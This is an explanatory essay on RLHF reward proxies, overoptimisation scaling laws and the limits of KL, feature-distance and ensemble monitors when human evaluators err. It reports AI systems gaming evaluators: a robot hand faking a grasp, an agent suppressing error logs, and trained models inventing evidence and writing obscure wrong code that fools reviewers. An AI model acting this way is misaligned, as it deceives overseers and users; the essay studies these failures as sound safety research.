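# Can more capable AI policies outrun what humans can validate?

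## How a reward proxy is validated and what the validation rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for it. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system uses those predictions as its reward, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots, and developers later applied it to chat assistants. The predictions are a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for whether the output is good. AI safety researchers do not yet know whether both proxies will remain reliable once systems become more capable than the people checking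 them.

### One training run, three rewards

Suppose a company wants a model that answers questions about a 900-page novel. A reader asks why the narrator sold the farm, and the model writes a paragraph in reply. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that produces an output for each input. For each question, the company samples two answers from the policy and pays a labeller to pick the better one. She has fifteen minutes and has not read the whole book, so she chooses by looking up a few passages and considering how plausible each answer sounds.

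The company then fits a reward model to thousands of such choices. This is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into choice probabilities. If answers A and B score R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points raises an answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores.

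We now have three quantities. The proxy reward, R_train, is the score the reward model gives an answer. The human label, R_human, is the labeller's verdict on that answer, reached in fifteen minutes with patchy knowledge of the novel. True quality, R*, is whether the answer is right about the novel, even if no one can tell.

Validation compares R_train with R_human. Developers hold back some labelled pairs and count how often the reward model picks the same answer as the labeller. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). By the usual standard, that is close to the best a reward model can do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rightly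 adds that developers should also test the finished system on held-out human judgements, but that test uses R_human too, so neither check compares anything with R*.

A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Write err(X, Y) for the share of comparisons on which X and Y pick different answers. Then

err(R_train, R*) ≤ err(R_train, R_human) + err(R_human, R*).

Held-out labels measure the first term on the right but not the second. If the reward model matches the labellers 95% of the time and the labellers are right 80% of the time, the reward model is right between 75% and 85% of the time, but the company sees only the 95% agreement rate.

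Researchers can check labellers by doing some of the labelling themselves. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They had reason to check, because labellers in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes poor average agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the crowdworkers who labelled for them. So R_human depends on who is judging. A researcher can audit a summary of a Reddit post in a minute or two, but auditing an answer about the novel might take days.

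### Goodhart's law and the case for fresh labels

Even the measurable term can change as the policy trains. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the longer answers in the company's first batch were usually better because they contained more of the plot. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy, which is trained to raise that score, starts padding its answers.

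Stiennon and colleagues observed this with real labellers. They trained policies against one reward model with varying amounts of optimisation, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but harder optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call this overoptimisation. To limit it, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained policy gives every output the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities become more different.

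Optimists have a better answer than a penalty, which is to keep collecting human labels during training. Once the policy starts padding its answers, labellers mark them down, and the next reward model learns not to treat length as quality. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the labels are collected at the start. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't learn to score, so the rallies went on without end. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

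This became ordinary practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) proposed "iterated online RLHF", in which each new version of the model supplies the answers that people label next. Sample quality improved, but the run also had about 20% more data and better settings than the one it was compared with. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that both that project and Meta's Llama 2 typically ran one round a week, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the practice with significant gains in both. The reasoning is hard to fault for tricks that people can see through, since these last only until the next batch of labels.

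### What the scaling studies measured

Tracing the rise and fall precisely would take more human labels than anyone wants to pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which they called the gold standard. They used it to generate 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on them. The proxies were deliberately smaller than the gold standard to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

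Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning the policy itself changes. Either way the proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

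- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the gain from optimising and β the rate at which that gain erodes. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance, even though the proxy score is then at a record high. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also helped, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

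They also estimated how much fresh labels should raise the final gold score. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula adds βd log k to the score. Four rounds add about 1.4βd and sixteen add 2.8βd, so each further gain of that size requires four times as many rounds. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds.

A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is only slightly reassuring about more capable policies, because it compares just two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that neither policy was strong enough to manipulate the proxy actively, and that their laws might break down for policies that are.

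They also acknowledged the study's main limitation, which is that it leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. The gold model's output counts as the truth by definition, so it cannot be wrong through haste, deception or lack of expertise. In terms of the inequality above, err(R_human, R*) is zero and the whole decline comes from R_train departing from the labels. The experiment therefore could not measure human error, though it provides a great deal of evidence about how well a reward model copies its labeller.

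Most later work still uses a model in place of human labellers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the relabelling loop that Gao and colleagues had only calculated. With one round of labels, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive if each round restarted the policy from its original state. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every design. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

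*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that the achievable gain from optimisation grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds little or no gain unless M also increases. Doubling the useful K requires roughly squaring M, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also holds for noisy labels, provided the errors are independent and most likely when two answers are nearly equal in true quality. Enough comparisons average out such errors, but they would not average out a mistake that all the labellers share.

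In the newest result, a developer who picked the reward model with the best held-out accuracy would usually have picked the worse one for training a policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of AI judge for creative writing. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the gold labels on a fixed test set more often than answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained against answer-only judges reached a higher peak. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues also note that their gold model, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, is a learned reference and not an established measure of good writing.

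### Two limits of the validated region

The validated region is the set of outputs on which R_train has been shown to track R*. It has two boundaries. The first is the coverage limit, where labelling stopped, so nobody has compared R_train with human judgement on outputs past it. The second is the judgement limit, past which people still label outputs but are wrong too often for their agreement with R_train to be strong evidence that it tracks R*.

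Fresh labels extend coverage and fix problems like padding. But suppose the policy learns to support its answers with genuine quotations that mean something else in context, taken from chapters that few labellers open. If labellers approve these answers in the next round, the new reward model predicts their approval more accurately, and agreement on held-out pairs rises. Another hundred thousand labels of the same kind would only make the reward model better at predicting the same mistake. Measuring how far the policy has drifted wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because that compares its outputs with earlier outputs, not with R*.

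More labels help when labellers' errors are random, because five labellers can outvote a tired one. Raising the limit on what labellers can judge correctly requires better judgement, for example from a labeller who has read the book, or one with a tool that shows each quotation in its original context.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, conceded that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition". In one experiment, a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, rather than by collecting more labels. The announcement is an early statement of the difficulty for RLHF, though not necessarily the first, and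 worries about machines that pursue a badly specified objective go back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. The later post *When Your AIs Deceive You* says more generally that RLHF can reward bad behaviour that looks better to evaluators than it is. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, extended the concern to whole societies, which might slowly break down as AI systems pursue what is easy to measure at the expense of what matters more.

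### Is human judgement the final bound?

The strong form of the claim is that no proxy reward can be trusted beyond the outputs people can judge, whatever else developers do. The weak form is that human judgement sets this limit unless something else carries information about R*.

The argument for the strong form comes from information theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats what a designer conveys about the true reward, R*, as a message. A proxy built from that message alone can contain no more information about R* than the message does. Under the paper's conditions, if a sufficiently capable agent maximises a fixed, outcome-based proxy, this leads to catastrophe unless the message is impractically long. The result does not strictly apply to relabelling, which changes the proxy, but the limit on information still does. If labellers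 cannot tell good answers from bad ones, their labels contain no information about R*, and neither would a reward model trained on those labels alone.

The word "alone" matters because a reward model normally starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text, possibly including the novel and criticism of it, and because some tasks have checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe how developers now train models on mathematics and code by comparing answers with known solutions and running programs against tests. For creative writing, open-ended questions and many-step tasks, they find that scores from reward models and AI judges are still proxies, and that human evaluators may need a model's help once a task approaches expert difficulty.

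The strong form is therefore false as a universal claim, because a program can correctly verify a result that no person could assess unaided. The weak form is much harder to dismiss. Under it, developers have to show, for each kind of task, what besides the labeller's opinion bears on whether an output is good, and how they know that it does.

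## What distribution-shift statistics can and cannot show about human error

Developers can rarely check a policy's outputs against R* during training, so they often monitor how far those outputs have moved from the ones they used to validate the proxy. This shift matters because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, good predictions on the original outputs do not guarantee good behaviour on the new ones.

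Distribution-shift statistics measure how far a policy's outputs have shifted. The common ones use the policy's probabilities, a reward model's internal features, or the scores that several reward models give the same output. None needs new human labels, so they are practical to compute throughout training.

### KL divergence from a reference model

The reference model is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. To compute the KL divergence, a developer samples answers y from the trained policy π, compares how likely each one is under the two models, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

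KL = average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Suppose the reference model has two possible answers to the question about the farm, each with probability 0.5, and training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The result is the same whether training favoured the right answer or the wrong one, because R* does not appear in the formula.

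For best-of-n sampling, researchers have usually taken the divergence to be log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher reward. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with most long texts.

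A KL divergence is hard to interpret from its size alone. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, best-of-n reached only about 10 nats at n = 60,000, while reinforcement learning used far more KL both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. The value also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the best-of-n bound as n − 1 − log n when the average runs over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. For the same two models at n = 1,000, that bound is 992 nats instead of 5.9.

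A harmful change can also be small in KL terms. Imagine that the reference model misuses a quotation in one answer per thousand and the trained policy does so in one answer per twenty. If nothing else changes, this fifty-fold increase in misleading answers adds about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that KL divergence adds up changes in probability without regard to their meaning. They note that a policy can therefore adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence, and that overoptimisation routinely occurs even under strict KL limits.

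### Distance in a reward model's features

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called internal features, before it computes a score. Answers that the model treats as similar get similar numbers, so a developer can look for answers whose numbers are far from those of all the familiar ones.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built an alarm on this idea. They ran answers from the reference model through a reward model and recorded the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features. For a new answer with features s, they computed the Mahalanobis distance:

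D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the answer and the mean. With many features, the matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. If the features follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each answer a p-value. Miao and colleagues flagged answers with p-values below a threshold such as 0.01 and used the flagged share as a measure of how much the policy was exploiting the reward model.

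Across four language models and fifteen datasets, exploitative answers lay much further out than normal ones. But GPT-4 decided which answers were exploitative by looking for common patterns of reward hacking. Any failure GPT-4 missed counted as a normal answer, so the experiments show only that the distance picks out failures GPT-4 can recognise.

The alarm also depends on an unusual reward model. Miao and colleagues trained theirs with an information bottleneck, which encourages the model to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They did not find the same outliers in standard reward models. An earlier version of the method, *InfoRM* (2024), also depended on this kind of reward model. It grouped the policy's answers into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference answer, and summed these distances, weighted by cluster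 size.

The bottleneck is poorly suited to detecting human error. If labellers do not notice that a quotation is out of context, the misuse does not affect their choices, so training does not push the reward model to represent it. Two answers that differ only in whether the quotation is used in context could then have nearly identical features. The method should work best on changes that labellers would have noticed anyway, such as padding or needless refusals.

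Some developers also penalize the distance during training. Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of D from the reward, which improved the resulting policies according to GPT-4 evaluations. A low distance is then weaker evidence that the policy has behaved well, because it is partly a result of the penalty.

### Disagreement between reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and watch for answers on which their scores diverge. If J models give scores r₁ to r_J with mean R, the disagreement is the average squared distance from the mean:

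D = (1/J) × Σ (r_j − R)².

If three models score an answer 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.67. If a plausible quotation wrongly raises all three scores by five points, the mean rises to 8 but the variance is still 0.67.

Disagreement between reward models can reveal problems that ordinary validation misses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and model size. The largest reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out summaries of Reddit posts, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different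 ones more than half the time. After reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed even less about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Disagreement among reward models is a useful warning that the preference data did not settle how to score the new outputs. But this warning failed when the models had all learned the same mistake. In the data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, and labellers preferred these no more often than they rejected them. After the policy was trained against the whole ensemble, roughly half of its answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts also doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved towards outputs for which every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

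Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that this limit applies to every ensemble. They split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u_j of its own. Averaging reduces the individual parts but not c, while disagreement depends only on the individual parts. The models can therefore disagree widely while their average is accurate, or agree closely while it is wrong. The proof is that adding any amount h to an answer's true quality and subtracting h from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so scores alone cannot show which version is true.

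Reward models trained on the same human labels have an obvious source of shared error, which is the labellers.

### Copying error and human error

The proxy's total error has two sources. Copying error is the gap between R_train and R_human, which held-out labels measure. Human error is the gap between R_human and R*, which they do not. The sum of the two is an upper limit on the total. If all three quantities are on a common scale from 0 to 1, there is also a lower limit for any output:

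|R_train − R*| ≥ |R_human − R*| − |R_train − R_human|.

A reward model that copies its labellers almost perfectly therefore has almost exactly their error.

Distribution-shift statistics are mostly signs of possible copying error, where the reward model fails to reproduce the labellers' judgments. A policy that has moved far from its starting point in KL divergence, or whose outputs have unusual features, is producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. When reward models disagree, at least one is copying the labellers incorrectly. In each case, new labels can reduce the copying error, but they don't correct the labellers' own mistakes.

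### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the company collects 100 answers about the novel, and its evaluators approve 90 of them. Perhaps 88 of the approved answers are right, or perhaps only 50 are. The answers, their probabilities, their scores and the evaluators' verdicts would be the same in either case.

If the ten rejected answers are wrong in both worlds, the evaluators have accepted 2 of 12 wrong answers in the better world and 40 of 50 in the worse one, so their false positive rates are 17% and 80%. But the company's records are the same in both worlds, so any statistic computed only from those records, such as KL divergence, feature distance or ensemble disagreement, has the same value in both.

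Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a version of this for whole training runs. They studied policies that learn from an automatic checker, which accepts or rejects each response and may accept wrong ones. They compared two worlds that differ only in which accepted responses are correct. Training starts from the same policy in both worlds, so with the same random choices, the policy samples the same responses, gets the same rewards and receives the same update. The next step then starts from identical policies again. By induction, the complete training records match at every step, including all gradients and probabilities.

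A monitor restricted to this record is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not accepted errors exist. Even a developer who knows that some accepted responses are wrong cannot reliably tell which ones. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses, because an adjustment that helps in one world does harm in another. The proof requires only that the verdicts be the same in both worlds, so it applies equally when the checker is a person.

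An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how far a checker's acceptance rate can exceed the share of correct responses. They trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but their checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also used the true verdict on a random quarter of the accepted responses to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

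A fair objection to the two-worlds argument is that the novel is a fixed text, so the correct answers about it are already settled, and someone with the book could in principle work out which world is real. The same goes for mathematics, where a false theorem could not have been true. Moya and colleagues accept this limit on their result, which rules out only a guarantee that holds whichever accepted responses are correct. Knowledge of the task can eliminate some of the possibilities, but using it means checking the answers against the book, which none of the shift statistics do. A program that did so reliably would be a new evaluator, whose accuracy a developer would have to establish.

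### Estimating accuracy without labels

Machine-learning researchers have methods for predicting accuracy on new data without labels, and some work well. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used labelled validation data to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of examples with confidence below it equalled the classifier's error rate. They then used the share of new examples below the same threshold as the predicted error rate on the new data. Across image and language benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

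Whether a classifier's accuracy after a shift can be estimated without new labels depends on the kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proved that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if assumptions about the shift also determine the correct labels. In their example, the same data are consistent with two error rates. One is right if the probability of each label for a given input stays the same (covariate shift), and the other if the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same (label shift).

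A covariate-shift correction can give the rate of human error under a new policy only if the developer knows R* for the old answers. Training doesn't change whether a given answer is right, so if the new answers fall within the range of the old ones, the developer can weight each old answer by how much more or less likely it has become and recalculate the error rate. If the developer uses human labels instead of R*, the calculation estimates how often the reward model agrees with the labellers, which is copying error again. The confidence threshold has the same problem.

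### A small shift does limit the growth of human error

The best case for shift statistics comes from a theorem. Treat every verdict as simply right or wrong, so that human error is a rate between 0 and 1. If the policy has barely moved, it is still producing mostly the same answers as before, and the labellers' error rate on those answers cannot have changed much. Pinsker's inequality makes this exact:

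human error under the new policy ≤ human error under the reference model + √(KL/2).

At 0.02 nats the last term is √0.01, or 0.10. If labellers were wrong about 5% of the reference model's answers, they are wrong about at most 15% of the new policy's, whatever the new policy has learned to do. This guarantee about human error needs no labels from the new policy.

This bound becomes uninformative at a divergence of only 2 nats, where it allows the error rate to rise by 1, the most any rate can rise. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 at any finite divergence, but at 2 nats it still allows a rise of 0.93. Best-of-n also has a simpler limit. The selected answer can be one that labellers misjudge only if at least one of the n samples is, so a starting error rate of p can grow to at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

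| Samples (n) | KL by the formula, in nats | Largest rise allowed by Pinsker's inequality | Highest human error if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 14.9% |
| 20 | 2.05 | no limit | 18.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | no limit | almost 100% |

The last column is much more reassuring for small n, and a developer who picks the best of four answers could reasonably rely on it. It provides no reassurance at n = 1,000, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, which can make a rare answer common. Wolf and colleagues continued runs past 200 nats, about a hundred times the level at which Pinsker's inequality stops being informative.

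Breaking a long run into short steps does not avoid this problem. A developer who resets the reference model after every round may see only 0.02 nats each time, but the inequality allows the error rate to rise by another 0.10 each round, so after ten rounds it no longer sets any limit. The inequality also assumes that the questions stay the same. If users start asking about longer and more obscure novels, labellers may be wrong far more often even though the policy is unchanged and its KL divergence is zero.

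Both limits also start from a known error rate. For summaries of Reddit posts, researchers can establish it by checking a sample carefully. For questions about the novel, labellers may already have been misjudging a third of the reference model's answers. If the policy never moved from the reference model, they would still misjudge that third, and every shift statistic would stay at its normal level. The theorem limits how much worse human judgement can become, but nobody knows how bad it was to begin with where the reference model's outputs were already too hard for the evaluators to judge.

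### What follows from an alarm, and from silence

An alarm is a good reason to read the outputs that triggered it, but it is weak evidence that they are bad, because training is supposed to change the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold score rose with KL divergence before it fell, so the policy was improving at first as it diverged. Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers want the policy to move away from the reference model when they can be confident that its answers are getting better. For example, if the policy learned to give an accurate chapter reference for every claim, its KL divergence would rise, its answers might have unusual features, and reward models that had never seen such references might disagree about them.

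If a distribution-shift statistic raises no alarm, that is not evidence that people can evaluate the outputs. When the starting human error is known and the shift is a few hundredths of a nat, the lack of an alarm supports a modest claim that human error has not grown much. Otherwise, a developer would expect no alarm whether or not people can evaluate the outputs.

We can tell those worlds apart only with information about R* that comes from outside the evaluators' unaided judgement. In the novel example, suppose a reader who knows the book well checks ten approved answers chosen at random. That reader would expect to find four or five mistakes in the worse world and usually none in the better one.

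The outside information also contains errors. Afrin and Shihab call such a source an anchor, and they show that random noise in a single anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. Two anchors can remove this effect if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. They compared two AI judges from different model families as possible anchors, and the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even on the mathematics problems, where the known answers served as one perfectly reliable anchor, 80 pairs of responses were too few for their method to give a useful guarantee, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000.

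## What happens when a policy is optimised against human judgement

Training a policy on human approval makes it produce more of whatever evaluators approve, which includes both right answers and wrong answers whose flaws they miss. The policy only has to produce such wrong answers occasionally for training to make them more common, and it doesn't need to intend to deceive.

### How selection changes the mistakes that remain

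Suppose 60% of the policy's answers about the novel are right, 30% contain obvious mistakes, such as a character who isn't in the book, and 10% contain subtle ones, such as a real quotation used out of context. The labeller approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with obvious mistakes and 90% of those with subtle ones. The company trains the policy to produce the same mix as the approved answers, then repeats the process.

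| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 82% | 85% |
| Obvious mistakes | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Hidden mistakes | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Answers the labeller approves | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 70% | 87% |

The policy has become much better, and an approved answer is now slightly less likely to be wrong (14%, down from 18%). But the labeller now accepts 87% of the wrong answers she sees, because training has removed most of the mistakes she could catch. Her judgement is the same as before. A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't show that a policy has got worse unless we also know how often it is right.

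The good outcome in this result depends on the labeller approving right answers at least as often as hidden mistakes. If she approves 95% of hidden mistakes, perhaps because a false answer can match her expectations better than a surprising true one, hidden mistakes gain slightly on right answers in every round and outnumber them after about 34 rounds. The good outcome also depends on the policy being able to find right answers. On questions where it can't, selection can only choose among mistakes. With the original approval rates and the same three-to-one mix of obvious and hidden mistakes, approval then climbs from 30% to 87% in two rounds while every answer stays wrong.

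A more capable policy can find more right answers and also make its wrong answers more convincing. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about which of these effects grows faster on work that people struggle to check.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses the problem mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what a policy did. Its main example is an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log.

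Let G be the true value of what happened. The evaluator sees the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the run by its average value under that belief, G_obs. If she chooses between runs by the usual preference formula, and the same events always produce the same log, then RLHF with unlimited comparisons trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs instead of G. Her mistakes can go in either direction:

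- overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Suppose that in the software example a working installation is worth 10 points, a failure the user can see is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −8, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. The installation works half the time, so an agent that reports errors averages 3 points, and the evaluator sees this correctly. If the agent suppresses error messages, its true average falls to 1. But when the evaluator sees an empty log, she thinks there is only a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent never tried, so she scores the run at −2 instead of −8. The apparent average is then 4, and RLHF favours hiding the errors. With these point values, this happens whenever she puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%.

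The paper calls this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if its average overestimation error and its average G_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy.

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Suppose a second package always installs correctly, but its installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The result is worth 10 points, but the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent skipped the job, so she gives it 5. A log thousands of lines long would convince her, but having to read it would reduce the result's value by 2 points. The agent learns to print the long log because this raises its score from 5 to 8, even though the true value falls from 10 to 8. The paper calls this overjustification, meaning that the average underestimation error and the average true value both fall.

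The central theorem compares a policy that is best according to RLHF, but not truly best, with a truly best policy that RLHF would not choose. The RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

The RLHF policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. This is possible only if people overestimate the RLHF policy more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

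The theorem doesn't give the size of either failure. It also assumes an evaluator who acts consistently on her beliefs, which the paper describes as optimistic. But it assumes that she doesn't know how the policy behaves. If she knew exactly, and reasoned perfectly, she would account for hidden errors and the gap would disappear.

If developers knew what evaluators believe when they see each log, they could fit a reward that takes those beliefs into account. This correction found the best action in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one, though the paper attributes one of those three successes to luck. In the fourth case, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. No number of comparisons can reveal how much the evaluator values each of those two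 outcomes separately.

### An experiment with real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training has this effect on real people. Earlier studies of misleading AI had used prompts, training data or rewards designed to produce the behaviour. Wen and colleagues tested whether it also appears when developers don't intend it.

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), each of which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. The policy, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The dataset's correct answers came from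 three to five people working without a time limit.

The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks the evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether they were judging the policy from before or after RLHF.

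For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on human verdicts about answers and arguments. They trained a second, general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, not far below the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

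Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

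The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting and 18.3 in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so a change in which questions the policy failed cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's RLHF training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote afterwards (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the averages don't come from a few easily misled people.

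The trained policy invented evidence more convincingly, chose quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, and defended one answer throughout, whereas before training it had sometimes switched to the other partway through. Its wrong programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests and completely convinced that evaluator, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

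Wen and colleagues also trained policies on R*, the dataset's correct answers and full sets of tests. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed reward. This control suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made people worse at judging.

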